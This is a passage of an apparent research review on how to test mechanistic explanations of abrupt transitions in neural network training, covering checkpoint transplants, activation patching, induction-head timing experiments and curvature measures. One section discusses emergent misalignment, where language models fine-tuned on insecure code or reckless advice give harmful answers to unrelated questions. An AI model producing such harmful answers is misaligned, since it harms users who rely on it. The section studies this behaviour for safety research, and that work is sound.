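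A mechanism from one network may not work in a separately trained one, which is a serious problem for transplant tests. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) aligned the coordinates of several networks and could still tell which donor network a function came from, but it cautions that a structure that can be detected won't necessarily work in another network. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) makes a similar distinction for grokking, where a property can be necessary within one run without being portable to another. Its hybrids combined the overall size of the weights from one run with their direction from another, and the type of circuit matched the run that supplied the direction.

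Checkpoints from a single run share a starting point, which should help keep their coordinates aligned, but the coordinates can still diverge. Fitting a map between checkpoints is risky because, as Sutter and colleagues proved, a sufficiently flexible map can produce a match almost anywhere.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used a simpler safeguard in a study of how a language model carries digits in addition. The study followed Olmo-3-7B through three successive checkpoints of its later training, but the patching experiment used only two of them: the one after the first stage, in which the model learns from example answers, and the final one. (Researchers also exchange internal states between base models and their fine-tuned versions, as in *Represented but misread* (2026).)

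Dalton paired addition problems that differed in whether a 1 was carried into a certain column. If the digits in that column are 3 and 4, the answer there is 7 without the carry and 8 with it, and neither sum carries a 1 into the next column. Dalton ran one checkpoint up to a certain layer, copied its internal states just before it computed that column, and let the later layers of the same or the other checkpoint finish the calculation. Each of the two checkpoints served as both donor and recipient, which gave four combinations.

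For the control, Dalton copied states from a run on the recipient's own problem. This kept the carry the same, so any effect must come from mixing the checkpoints. Subtracting this effect leaves the effect of the carry.

Before comparing checkpoints, Dalton tested whether the method worked with donors and recipients from the same checkpoint. Dalton used 16 problems to choose the layers and the length of text to copy, then tested the method on 64 others, where it failed. The average effect on the log-probability of the predicted digit was −0.006 nats in the earlier checkpoint and −0.016 in the later one. The model preferred the predicted digit in only 42% of cases and never produced the complete predicted answer.

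Dalton also ran the four combinations on 15 pairs of problems from the models' own written reasoning. Here the effects were positive, between 0.21 and 0.38 nats at the main layer, which multiplies the odds of the predicted digit by about 1.2 to 1.5. States from one checkpoint worked about as well in the other as in their own. This tentatively suggests that both checkpoints represent the carry in the same way, though Dalton rightly treats the result as exploratory because the sample is small and the method had failed its main check.

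A transplant between checkpoints is hard to interpret unless the same transplant works within one checkpoint. If it fails in both settings, the checkpoints may use different coordinates, or the researcher may have copied the wrong thing. In Dalton's experiments, simple classifiers predicted the incoming carry from the models' states at the end of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the states along the direction the classifiers used had no measurable effect on the answers, and none of Dalton's methods could reliably control the carry information.

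The two checkpoints also come from different stages of training, not from either side of a sudden improvement, so Dalton's main contribution to the question of transitions is the experimental design.

### Mechanisms that patching cannot tell apart

A successful transplant can still support more than one account of the mechanism. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that the internal states an experiment reaches limit which mechanisms it can distinguish, regardless of the outputs.

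A network might have two parts, A and B, where B normally copies A. Both equal 1 on the original prompt. One theory is that the network's output is A + B. Another is that the parts also interact, so the output is A + B + 5(A − 1)(B − A).

| Experiment | A | B | A + B | With the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Change A and let B follow | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Change B alone | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
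| Change A and hold B at its old value | 3 | 1 | 4 | −16 |

The theories make different predictions only when the researcher sets both parts, rather than changing one and letting the network determine the other.

Kadu and colleagues prove that when part B depends linearly on part A, changing one part at a time can't detect 30% of the dimensions in the space of cubic mechanisms. With five parts, the figure is 71%. In their 185 runs on three language models, however, no cubic mechanism was completely undetectable by changing one part at a time. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection between the parts had a mean-square signal more than ten times as large when they changed both parts together.

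Transplanting a part between checkpoints moves it into a network whose other parts also differ, so an attention head may not have the same effect in the early network as in the late one. Induction heads, for example, work only together with a head in an earlier layer. Transplanting either late head alone into the early network might do nothing, even if transplanting both would produce the whole behaviour. A researcher who moved one head at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither was part of the missing mechanism.

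The solution is to run four versions of the early network: unchanged, with late A, with late B, and with both. If late B has the same effect with and without late A, that effect carries over. *Same Targets, Different Computation* makes this kind of comparison between base models and their fine-tuned versions by applying the same late layers to states from each.

Kadu and colleagues applied the same idea within GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They measured the effect of a head that copies the correct name, then changed an earlier head that helps direct it and measured the effect again. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size, and the result held in all eight sentence patterns of a second experiment on new prompts. Measuring one head at a time was therefore probably adequate for that pair in a finished network. During a transition, when both heads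 may still be forming, the interaction could be much larger.

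## Making the transition come earlier or later

Ablations and transplants show what a mechanism does in a saved checkpoint, but not whether its formation caused the transition. Barez and colleagues point out that removing an induction head from a finished model shows that the model relies on it at that stage, but that the ability could have developed for some other reason. To test for causation, researchers change the training run so that the mechanism forms more or less easily, and see whether the transition comes earlier or later.

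If the formation of a mechanism causes the transition, helping the mechanism form should make the transition come earlier, and hindering it should delay or prevent the transition. Abilities that don't use the mechanism should still appear at their usual time. If researchers understand how the mechanism forms, they should also be able to predict how much earlier or later the transition will come.

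### When a shift is evidence

Suppose a network can do a task only once it has two parts, A and B, which develop separately. The table shows the training step at which each part is ready, and when the network learns this task and an unrelated one.

| Change to training | A ready | B ready | Task learned | Unrelated task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| A develops twice as fast | 1,500 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
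| A develops half as fast | 6,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| A never forms | Never | 8,000 | Never | 15,000 |
| B develops twice as fast | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| Everything develops twice as fast | 1,500 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 7,500 |

If speeding up or slowing down the development of one part of a network shifts the transition, this shows that the part limits the pace. A part may still be essential even if changing its speed doesn't shift the transition. For example, a network may need both A and B, but doubling or halving A's speed has no effect if B still develops more slowly.

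In the last two rows, the network learns the task at the same step, and only the unrelated task shows that one of the interventions sped up learning in general. Raising the learning rate is the obvious example. Weight decay also acts on the whole network, which complicates many experiments on grokking.

A shift in timing also doesn't show that anything inside the network changed abruptly. In the two-weight network described earlier, larger starting weights make the jump come earlier by a predictable amount, even though the network learns by the same mechanism throughout.

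### Building part of the induction circuit into the network

In the best-known timing experiment, Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads appear in the same window as the sudden gain from longer context described earlier, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. They call this gain in-context learning. To detect induction heads, they fed each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much attention each head paid to the token an induction head should pick.

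The timing alone did not rule out that the models learned at this point to combine layers in general. Induction heads normally rely on a head in an earlier layer, so they may have been only one of several mechanisms that this ability made possible.

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that induction no longer needed two layers. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each position it can see. They replaced the key at position j with a mixture,

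σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_(j−1),

where k_j is the ordinary key and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With these "smeared keys", a position's key can carry information about the token before it. A single head can then find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed.

If induction heads are responsible for the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the transition, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should shift in time and the rest should happen at the usual time.

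One-layer models with smeared keys went through the transition, while ordinary one-layer models did not. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models with the same training. Olsson and colleagues report that in-context learning and induction heads shifted together. They write that the shift also occurs in larger models, but they present only one- and two-layer models with smeared keys.

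The one-layer result is good evidence that in-context learning can improve this much without combining layers. The one-layer models still changed abruptly, which suggests that the need for two layers isn't the only reason for the abruptness.

In the small models, the transition came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with the learning-rate warm-up over the first 1.5 billion. The warm-up can't explain the shift in timing, because the models with smeared keys had the same warm-up as the ordinary models used for comparison.

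Smearing the keys may affect more than induction, though, because it changes every head, and some heads may use information about the previous token for other purposes. Olsson and colleagues also trained each model only once, so it is hard to tell how much the timing varies by chance.

Their ablations are stronger evidence about what the heads do. In small attention-only models, induction heads supplied almost all of the in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. The ablations are harder to interpret in models that also have MLP layers, which process each position separately, because in-context learning could depend on interactions between attention and MLP layers.

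Olsson and colleagues rate their own evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as follows.

| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys move both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | No ablations |

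The large models also have far fewer checkpoints, saved at step counts that double each time. For the four smaller models of that series, only one checkpoint falls within the 2.5-to-5-billion-token window, at about 4.3 billion.

### Supplying the parts one at a time

Smeared keys make one part of the induction circuit unnecessary. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) supplied different parts of the circuit from the start of training to see how the plateau changed.

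One experiment used small two-layer transformers trained on handwritten characters. Each example contained two characters, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one of the characters. The network had to give the matching label. Labels were assigned afresh in every example, so the network couldn't memorize them. It first learned to pick one of the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. It stayed at that level for a while, then suddenly climbed to over 99.9%.

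In the circuit for this task, the first layer copies information about each character to the position of the label that follows it. A head in the second layer matches the repeated character to this information, attends to the corresponding label, and copies that label to the output.

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they held chosen activations at ideal values throughout training while the rest of the network learned as usual. For simplicity, they left only one head active in the second layer.

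| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a sudden drop |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous position | Rest of the circuit | Almost unchanged |
| Whole first-layer part | Matching and copying the label | Plateau, then a drop that takes about 38% as long |
| Copying the label | First-layer part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop that takes about 25% as long |
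| First-layer part and copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| First-layer part and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential fall |

The plateau largely disappeared when only one part was left to learn. We would expect this if the parts act like multiplied weights. Before this experiment, researchers had mostly focused on matching, so the importance of copying the label was a new finding.

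None of these runs leaves only the first-layer part to be learned, so the evidence that it also develops smoothly on its own is indirect. Clamping the first layer also made the task somewhat easier, because it kept apart two kinds of information that the network normally has to separate.

Singh and colleagues describe the three parts as smoothly evolving. Each part does evolve smoothly when the others are in place, but it may not have done so in the ordinary run. In the two-weight network, if b is fixed at 1 from the start, a reaches half its target after about 0.7 units of time, with no plateau. In that network's ordinary run, a is still 0.05 at t = 4 and then climbs to 0.95 by t = 8.

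Singh and colleagues found the same thing in their own networks. When they took checkpoints from ordinary training and made every part except label copying work perfectly, the loss still dropped suddenly across checkpoints. The parts first slowed each other's learning and then sped it up, so the threshold comes from the training dynamics.

### Many heads, one transition

With all eight second-layer heads active, several became induction heads, and their contributions were largely additive. The strongest head could solve about 98% of the examples alone, and so could the other seven together. Removing any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect.

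Barez and colleagues attribute the sharp transition to the combined effect of multiple heads. But when Singh and colleagues trained networks with just one second-layer head, each network still went through a sudden transition, so the sharpness doesn't come from adding up the heads. It more likely comes from how the parts of the circuit depend on one another.

The one-head networks all learned the task, but later than the network with eight heads. The extra heads affected the timing even though the network didn't need them, so a delay alone doesn't show that the missing component was necessary.

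Singh and colleagues also delayed the transition by training on data with more kinds of character or more labels. They used clamping to find which part had slowed. More characters made matching, but not copying, slower to learn, and more labels did the reverse. This evidence is unusually specific because each change slowed only the part it should affect.

The results also depend on how researchers supply a part. Singh and colleagues first froze the first layer at the weights of a trained network. The second layer learned much faster when that network had the same random starting weights as the new one than when it had different ones. This was again a problem of mismatched internal coordinates, so they clamped activations instead. Even then, forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous position slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of those heads normally help copy the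 label.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tested the opposite intervention, removing everything except the suspected mechanism. It describes a small model's training with 19 numbers, three of which grow large and together form an induction head. When training could change only those three, the induction head emerged at about the same time or slightly earlier, so the other 16 did not speed it up in that model.

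### Attention during a loss plateau

Gopalani and Hu used a different task to test whether slow learning of attention causes the plateau. Their network received 16 numbers and had to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. It had one layer and one attention head, and they left out the softmax so that it could not cause the delay.

The network quickly learned to copy the first number, but its loss then stayed nearly flat. During this plateau, it tended to repeat the same output, and its internal states at different positions became almost parallel.

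To track hidden progress, Gopalani and Hu calculated the share of attention that went to the numbers needed for each output. This share rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the run, and it was already rising noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss had barely moved.

They then multiplied the attention on the relevant numbers by a constant. A factor of 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it. The internal states stayed nearly parallel only briefly with the factor of 10, and much longer with the smaller factors. Increasing the attention partway through the plateau also made the improvement come earlier.

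Making the transition come both earlier and later is stronger evidence than only making it come earlier. But multiplying attention by 10 makes a good attention pattern easier to learn and also immediately gives the later layers a much stronger signal from the relevant numbers. The signal can grow because, without a softmax, the attention weights need not add up to a fixed total. A useful comparison would be a network that applies the same multiplier to irrelevant numbers.

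In a second experiment, Gopalani and Hu took a trained network's embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and the weights that determine its attention, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The new network learned much faster and had no significant plateau. When they instead supplied the trained MLP, or the trained embeddings and output layer, the plateau remained.

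These comparisons make attention the most likely bottleneck, and they rule out that just any trained component would help. The MLP comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the frozen attention weights came with the embeddings they were trained on, while the frozen MLP was paired with newly initialized embeddings and attention. The MLP may therefore have failed to help partly because of mismatched coordinates. The network probably needs the MLP too, so the result shows only that the MLP wasn't what delayed the transition.

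### Predicting the delay from the data

Researchers can also change the timing by altering the training data instead of the network. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how large this effect would be. Sparse attention is attention to only a few tokens, and induction heads and many other mechanisms rely on it.

In their simplest task, the network receives T random vectors, each with d components, and the answer depends only on the last one. The network has to learn where to look and what to do with the vector it finds there. Let w measure how well it has learned what to do, and let g be the amount by which the relevant vector's attention score exceeds the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they change at the rates

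w′ = k(1 + g) and g′ = kw, where k = 1/(T√d).

At first only w can grow, because attending more to the right vector doesn't help until the network can make some use of it. After that, w and g speed up each other's growth. Both rates contain the factor k, so halving k doubles the time this growth takes. The length of the plateau should therefore be roughly proportional to T√d, apart from a slowly changing logarithm. If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, it gets B times as much attention at the start, and the plateau should be B times shorter.

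Simulations of this simple model matched the prediction almost exactly. The length of the plateau grew as T^0.99 and d^0.49, and shrank as B^(−0.99).

In two-layer transformers, the length of the plateau changed in the expected direction but not always by the expected amount. Showing the relevant token twice should halve the plateau, and the fitted formula gives a cut of about 43%. Quadrupling d should double the plateau, but the formula makes it six times as long. Zucchet and colleagues found that these relationships depend on the architecture, the task and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). Replacing the common optimizer Adam with plain gradient descent delayed the transition substantially.

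Zucchet and colleagues then turned to a task that transformers usually solve with an induction head. The network sees a list of pairs, followed by the first item of one pair, and has to give the second. The delay before the transition grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. They suspect the effect is so large because two layers have to learn sparse attention together. Both layers did learn it at the same time, in a single transition.

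Repeating the relevant item within the list made the transition come up to four times earlier. Making certain items more common across the training examples made it come up to twice as early. Both effects were measured on examples without repetition, so the network had learned something that carried over to them.

Too much repetition, however, led to solutions that did not generalize. If the relevant pair appears several times in a list, the network can often succeed by choosing the most common second item, a strategy that fails when nothing repeats. Changing the data can alter which mechanism forms and when, so an earlier jump in training accuracy isn't enough to show that the same transition happened earlier.

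### Giving induction examples more weight at different times

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, tested whether the timing of extra training on the relevant data matters. They trained a language model with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps. In each altered run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps. An induction head could predict these tokens because they complete a pair seen earlier in the text.

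Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000 and were strongest at about step 9,000.

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Formed late or failed to become stable |
| 2,000–2,500 | Formed at about the usual time, but stayed strong for longer |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed rapidly during the extra weighting, as early as about step 5,000 |

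The same extra weight hurt at step 1,000 but helped at step 4,000, so something relevant in the network must have changed in between. That change came well before induction heads normally appeared, which suggests that the network had already been making hidden progress towards them.

Lee and colleagues found an independent sign of this progress. They sampled many sets of model parameters close to each checkpoint and measured whether the losses on different induction tokens rose and fell together. This connection strengthened slowly over the first 2,000 steps and then much faster. Extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads only once this faster stage had begun.

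All the runs had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order, which rules out two common sources of chance variation. But with only one starting point, it is unclear whether the same steps would be right for another run. Giving extra weight to some tokens also increases the total loss and the size of the gradients. A run that gives the same extra weight to other tokens would show how much of the effect is specific to induction.

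Lee and colleagues say that induction heads formed gradually in the unaltered run, while the well-timed interventions made them form rapidly. The speed of a transition can therefore depend on the data the network sees at that moment, even if the same mechanism forms.

*Patterning* (2026) reports a similar experiment with four random seeds. Suppressing induction tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while giving them more weight made the heads form earlier and become stronger. Models trained with four times the usual weight on these tokens often had three induction heads, compared with one or two in ordinary models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) uses a related method on much larger models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, leaving certain tokens out of the loss to suppress copying throughout training.

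*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over the run, even though the heads formed suddenly. This seems at first to contradict the finding that timing matters. The researchers replaced influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were emerging, with influential examples from earlier or later in training. These worked better than random replacements, whichever period they came from.

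But the two studies varied different things. Lee and colleagues changed when the network got the extra training, while the replacement experiment changed where the examples came from and always used them in the same 100 steps. Useful examples may well occur throughout the data but help only once the network can learn from them.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* concludes that progress accumulates steadily until the transition happens on its own. Its evidence is that induction heads kept developing even when 95% of the examples in a 100-step window were masked, which suggests that no special batch of data triggered the change. But those 100 steps are only about 7% of the training up to that point, so the network had already seen most of the data that came before the transition.

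### What a convincing timing experiment needs

The most important control is an intervention of the same size aimed somewhere else. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) trained networks to combine permutations and calculated in advance which directions their input representations should end up using. Moving the representations towards these directions during training made the networks generalize earlier. Moving them equally far towards random directions, or increasing the gradient noise a hundredfold, had little effect, so the benefit can't come just from disturbing the networks.

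Researchers also need enough runs to know how much the timing varies on its own. Jeong and colleagues trained 20 unaltered runs that differed only in their random seed, and generalization arrived between step 27,600 and step 160,500. Given that nearly sixfold spread, one altered run that generalizes twice as early as one unaltered run is almost no evidence that the alteration changed the timing.

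Starting both runs from the same checkpoint and changing only one thing between them can reduce this variation. Barez and colleagues call this a forked-run experiment. A third run that continues from the checkpoint with no change is a useful check. If it doesn't reproduce the original run, stopping and restarting had an effect of its own, for example because the optimizer lost its record of past gradients.

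It also helps to try several strengths of the intervention, in both directions, and to predict the shifts beforehand. The shifts should be larger than the gaps between checkpoints. Researchers should measure at least one unrelated ability in the same runs, since a general speed-up would shift that ability too.

The final tests should be run on ordinary data and, where possible, with the intervention removed. A network trained with its attention multiplied by 10 may come to depend on the multiplier. If its performance collapses when the multiplier is removed, it didn't reach the usual solution earlier.

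Tracking only the heads that matter at the end of an ordinary run is risky as well. Xu found that the heads responsible for induction change considerably during training. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the first published checkpoint had almost completely lost that role by the end. An intervention could make induction appear earlier but in different heads, so testing every head at every checkpoint is safer.

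Researchers can combine the timing experiment with ablations to test whether the network switched to a different mechanism. Suppose ablations show that the network depends on one set of heads before the transition and another set after it. If an intervention makes the transition happen 3,000 steps earlier, the switch between the two sets should also happen about 3,000 steps earlier. If the timing of the switch doesn't change, the change in mechanism probably didn't cause the jump.

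## How the weights move and how the loss curves around them

Ablations, transplants and timing experiments require a candidate mechanism. Without one, researchers can still track how the weights move and measure the curvature of the loss around them. These tests work on any network with saved checkpoints, but most describe all the weights together, so a sudden change in the measurement doesn't identify a particular mechanism.

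### Four measures of movement

The weights at any moment can be treated as a single point, θ, in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves this point, and four numbers describe its path.

- Step length is the distance between θ before and after one update.
- Distance from the start is the straight-line distance between the current θ and the initial one.
- Path length is the sum of all the step lengths so far.
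- The angle between successive updates is near 0° if the weights keep going the same way, 90° if each update is unrelated to the last, and 180° if each undoes the last.

Suppose three networks each take 10,000 steps of length 0.01.

| Course | Path length | Distance from the start | Angle between successive updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100 | 100 | 0° |
| A new random direction at each step | 100 | About 1 | About 90° |
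| Back and forth | 100 | 0 | 180° |

Path length also depends on how often researchers save checkpoints. If they save one every 100 steps and add up the distances between them, they still get 100 for the straight line, but only about 10 for the random course.

### Path length as a clock

A jump plotted against training steps may only mean that the weights moved faster for a while. Researchers can check this by plotting against path length instead. The table applies this check to the first 10 units of time in the two-weight network described earlier.

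| Share of the run | Loss, if the share is of time | Loss, if the share is of path length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The plateau disappears when the loss is plotted against path length. The weights cover only about 15% of their path in the first half of the run, so the loss should change little during that time. If a jump remains in this plot, as the breaks in BERT did when Chen and colleagues tried something similar, the network's behaviour changed more per unit of movement than before. A softmax inside the network or a new mechanism could cause this.

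Path length works less well as a clock with the usual training methods. Training on small random batches adds noise to every step, and if the noise is large, path length grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The optimizer Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so the steps stay roughly the same length even on a plateau, and path length mostly tracks the learning rate. The weights' distance from their starting point is less sensitive to noise, but it is an awkward clock because it can shrink.

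A jump that disappears when training is plotted against path length instead of steps may still involve a new mechanism. Suppose a network replaces a lookup mechanism with a rule-based one within 50 steps, and its weights cover half of their total path in those steps. The replacement then takes up half of the graph and looks gradual.

A burst of speed is weak evidence of a new mechanism for the same reason. In plain gradient descent, doubling the learning rate doubles the length of the next step, whatever the network is computing. The two-weight network speeds up without forming a new mechanism. A switch between mechanisms may also produce no burst if it happens slowly.

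### A sharp turn during fine-tuning

The direction in which the weights move might be more informative than their speed. The best-known example comes from fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Language models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

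In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with a very small change to the weights. They froze the original model and trained only an addition to it, the product of a column vector and a row vector. These two vectors make up the whole fine-tune, so it is easy to follow how they change during training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how researchers detect a turn in that course. They take one of the vectors at steps t − 5, t and t + 5, subtract the middle one from the other two, and compute the cosine of the angle between the differences. The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and +1 if it doubles back. To compare the timing with behaviour, researchers plot the cosine over training next to the share of misaligned answers at successive checkpoints.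 According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues found a sharp turn that coincided with a sharp change from aligned to misaligned behaviour.

The cosine can also spike when a vector slows down on a straight course, because noise then makes up more of each difference. If each difference combines steady movement of size m with random noise of size s, the cosine is about −m²/(m² + s²). It is −0.9 when the movement is three times the noise and −0.1 when it is a third of the noise. Rao and colleagues left out differences shorter than a fixed cutoff, which should remove the worst cases.

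They repeated the experiment on a model with 14 billion weights, fine-tuning it first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The cosine spiked near step 200 of the first stage but not in the later stages, and they found no link between the spike and the misalignment scores. They conclude that the internal signature is unreliable.

This is a useful warning but not a decisive refutation. They compare a spike from the run with the smallest possible addition to misalignment scores from a run with a much larger one, and they don't report repeated runs with different seeds. The missing spike in the third stage is also hard to interpret, because in their first experiments the model did not become misaligned again at that stage. It did so only after they made the safe answers about as long as the risky ones, and they don't say which version the weight measurements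 come from.

### What changed in the fine-tuned model?

Dating the change in behaviour is as hard as dating the turn. In these studies, another language model, the judge, rates each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 and is still coherent. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that the judge used only about ten different values, so the reported rate was an extreme case of a thresholded metric and mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score.

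Other measurements suggest more gradual change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually tracked the logarithm of the training loss, rising as the loss fell. They also tried various learning-rate schedules, including cyclic ones, and none produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same loss.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) seem to disagree. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, they report that misalignment emerges late. They fine-tuned models on insecure code for 40 steps and looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly less aligned than a model trained on secure code. By that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the task on average. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment hardly changed until step 8 and then fell sharply.

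The two results may be compatible. Suppose the loss falls from 1.6 to 0.8, then to 0.4, then to 0.2. If misalignment is linear in the logarithm of the loss, each halving adds the same amount of misalignment, but the first accounts for 57% of the fall in the loss and the last for only 14%. Most of the task could then be learned before most of the misalignment appears, without any abrupt change. A significance test also has a threshold, and with more test questions it would probably have detected the decline earlier.

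Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch that broke the total change in a fine-tuned model's behaviour into parts. Alignment made up only about 3% of the change and declined last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. In earlier work, *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold and Schäfer (2024) looked for transitions without choosing a property to watch, by measuring the statistical distance between a model's output distributions under different conditions. This method can find when the outputs change most, but if alignment is only 3% of the change, that moment may reflect a change in writing style. A turn in the weights may also reflect a change in style rather than in alignment.

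Interventions provide better evidence about the mechanism. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process identical answers under instructions describing the speaker as reckless or cautious, and extracted the directions in which its activations differed. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the extracted directions to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

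This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened something the model already had, which would be a change in degree rather than kind. But the removal also wiped out the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have blocked learning more broadly, and all the results come from one model. They don't establish how fast the strengthening happened, but unlike the turn in the weights, they identify what was strengthened.

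### Curvature and the learning rate

The slope of the loss determines where the weights go next, and its curvature determines how quickly that slope changes as they move. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of weights, describes this curvature. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in that direction. If the slope is zero, moving a small distance x in that direction changes the loss by about λx²/2.

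Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* that most eigenvalues in trained networks lie close to zero and form the bulk, while a few outliers are much larger. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

The main problem with sharpness is that it depends on the learning rate. In gradient descent on the loss λx²/2 with learning rate η, each step replaces x with (1 − ηλ)x, which shrinks towards zero only if the curvature λ is below 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 250, each step would multiply x by −1.5, so x would alternate in sign and keep growing in size.

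Real networks tend to drift up to this limit and stay there. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, sharpness often hovers around 2/η or exceeds it, even as the loss keeps falling, as Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*. Two otherwise identical networks trained at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02 will therefore tend to level off at a sharpness of about 200 and 100, respectively. If a researcher doubles the learning rate partway through a run, sharpness may suddenly halve, though no mechanism has changed. With random batches or Adam, the limit is different but still depends on the training settings.

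A simple control is to repeat the run at another learning rate. If the curvature levels off at a new value, in inverse proportion to the learning rate, while the ability appears as it did before, the optimizer causes the levelling-off. This control helps assess reports that curvature changes before a network generalizes.

Even at a fixed learning rate, curvature can change without a new mechanism. In the two-weight network with a target of 1 and equal weights, the two eigenvalues are 3u − 1 and 1 − u, where u is the product of the weights. Sharpness, the larger eigenvalue, is 1 on the plateau, falls to 0.5 when u is halfway to its target, and ends at 2. The mechanism stays the same throughout, even though most of this change happens during the jump and is permanent.

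Sharpness can also change when the function doesn't. The two-weight network computes the same function with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1. At these solutions the sharpness is the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. Larger networks can be rescaled in the same way where a layer uses the common ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Multiplying the weights going into that layer by 10 and dividing the weights coming out by 10 doesn't change the output.

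This rescaling also undermines measures of how far the weights move, since the two solutions are about 9 units apart. Tuci and colleagues note that flat solutions can generalize badly and sharp ones can generalize well, citing examples of both. In their theory, generalization depends on the whole set of Hessian eigenvalues, so tracking only the largest leaves out relevant information.

Curvature is more informative along directions already linked to a behaviour. Nadaf built a set of such directions from the weight changes of three misaligned models. In the original model, the total curvature along them was about seven times that along random directions. Tracking this quantity across checkpoints would test a specific mechanism, which overall sharpness cannot do.

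### When a jump in the eigenvalues comes from a threshold

Researchers often look for an eigenvalue that separates from the bulk, because it suggests the network has learned something that stands out from random noise. The eigenvalue can separate suddenly even if the network learns steadily.

Take a very large symmetric matrix of random numbers, scaled so that its eigenvalues fill the range from −2 to 2. Now add a planted signal, k·vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1 and k is the signal's strength. To find where the signal produces an eigenvalue, let g(z) be the average of 1/(z − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ of the random matrix. A separate eigenvalue appears at z if k·g(z) = 1. For this type of matrix, z = g + 1/g, so putting in g = 1/k gives

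z = k + 1/k.

Outside the bulk, g is below 1, so this solution exists only if k exceeds 1. Otherwise the top eigenvalue stays at 2, the edge of the bulk. In the table, k grows steadily by 1 every 3,000 training steps. The last column gives the squared cosine of the angle between the top eigenvector and the signal, which is 1 − 1/k² once k exceeds 1.

| Step | Signal strength k | Top eigenvalue | Match between top eigenvector and signal |
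|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3,600 | 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 |
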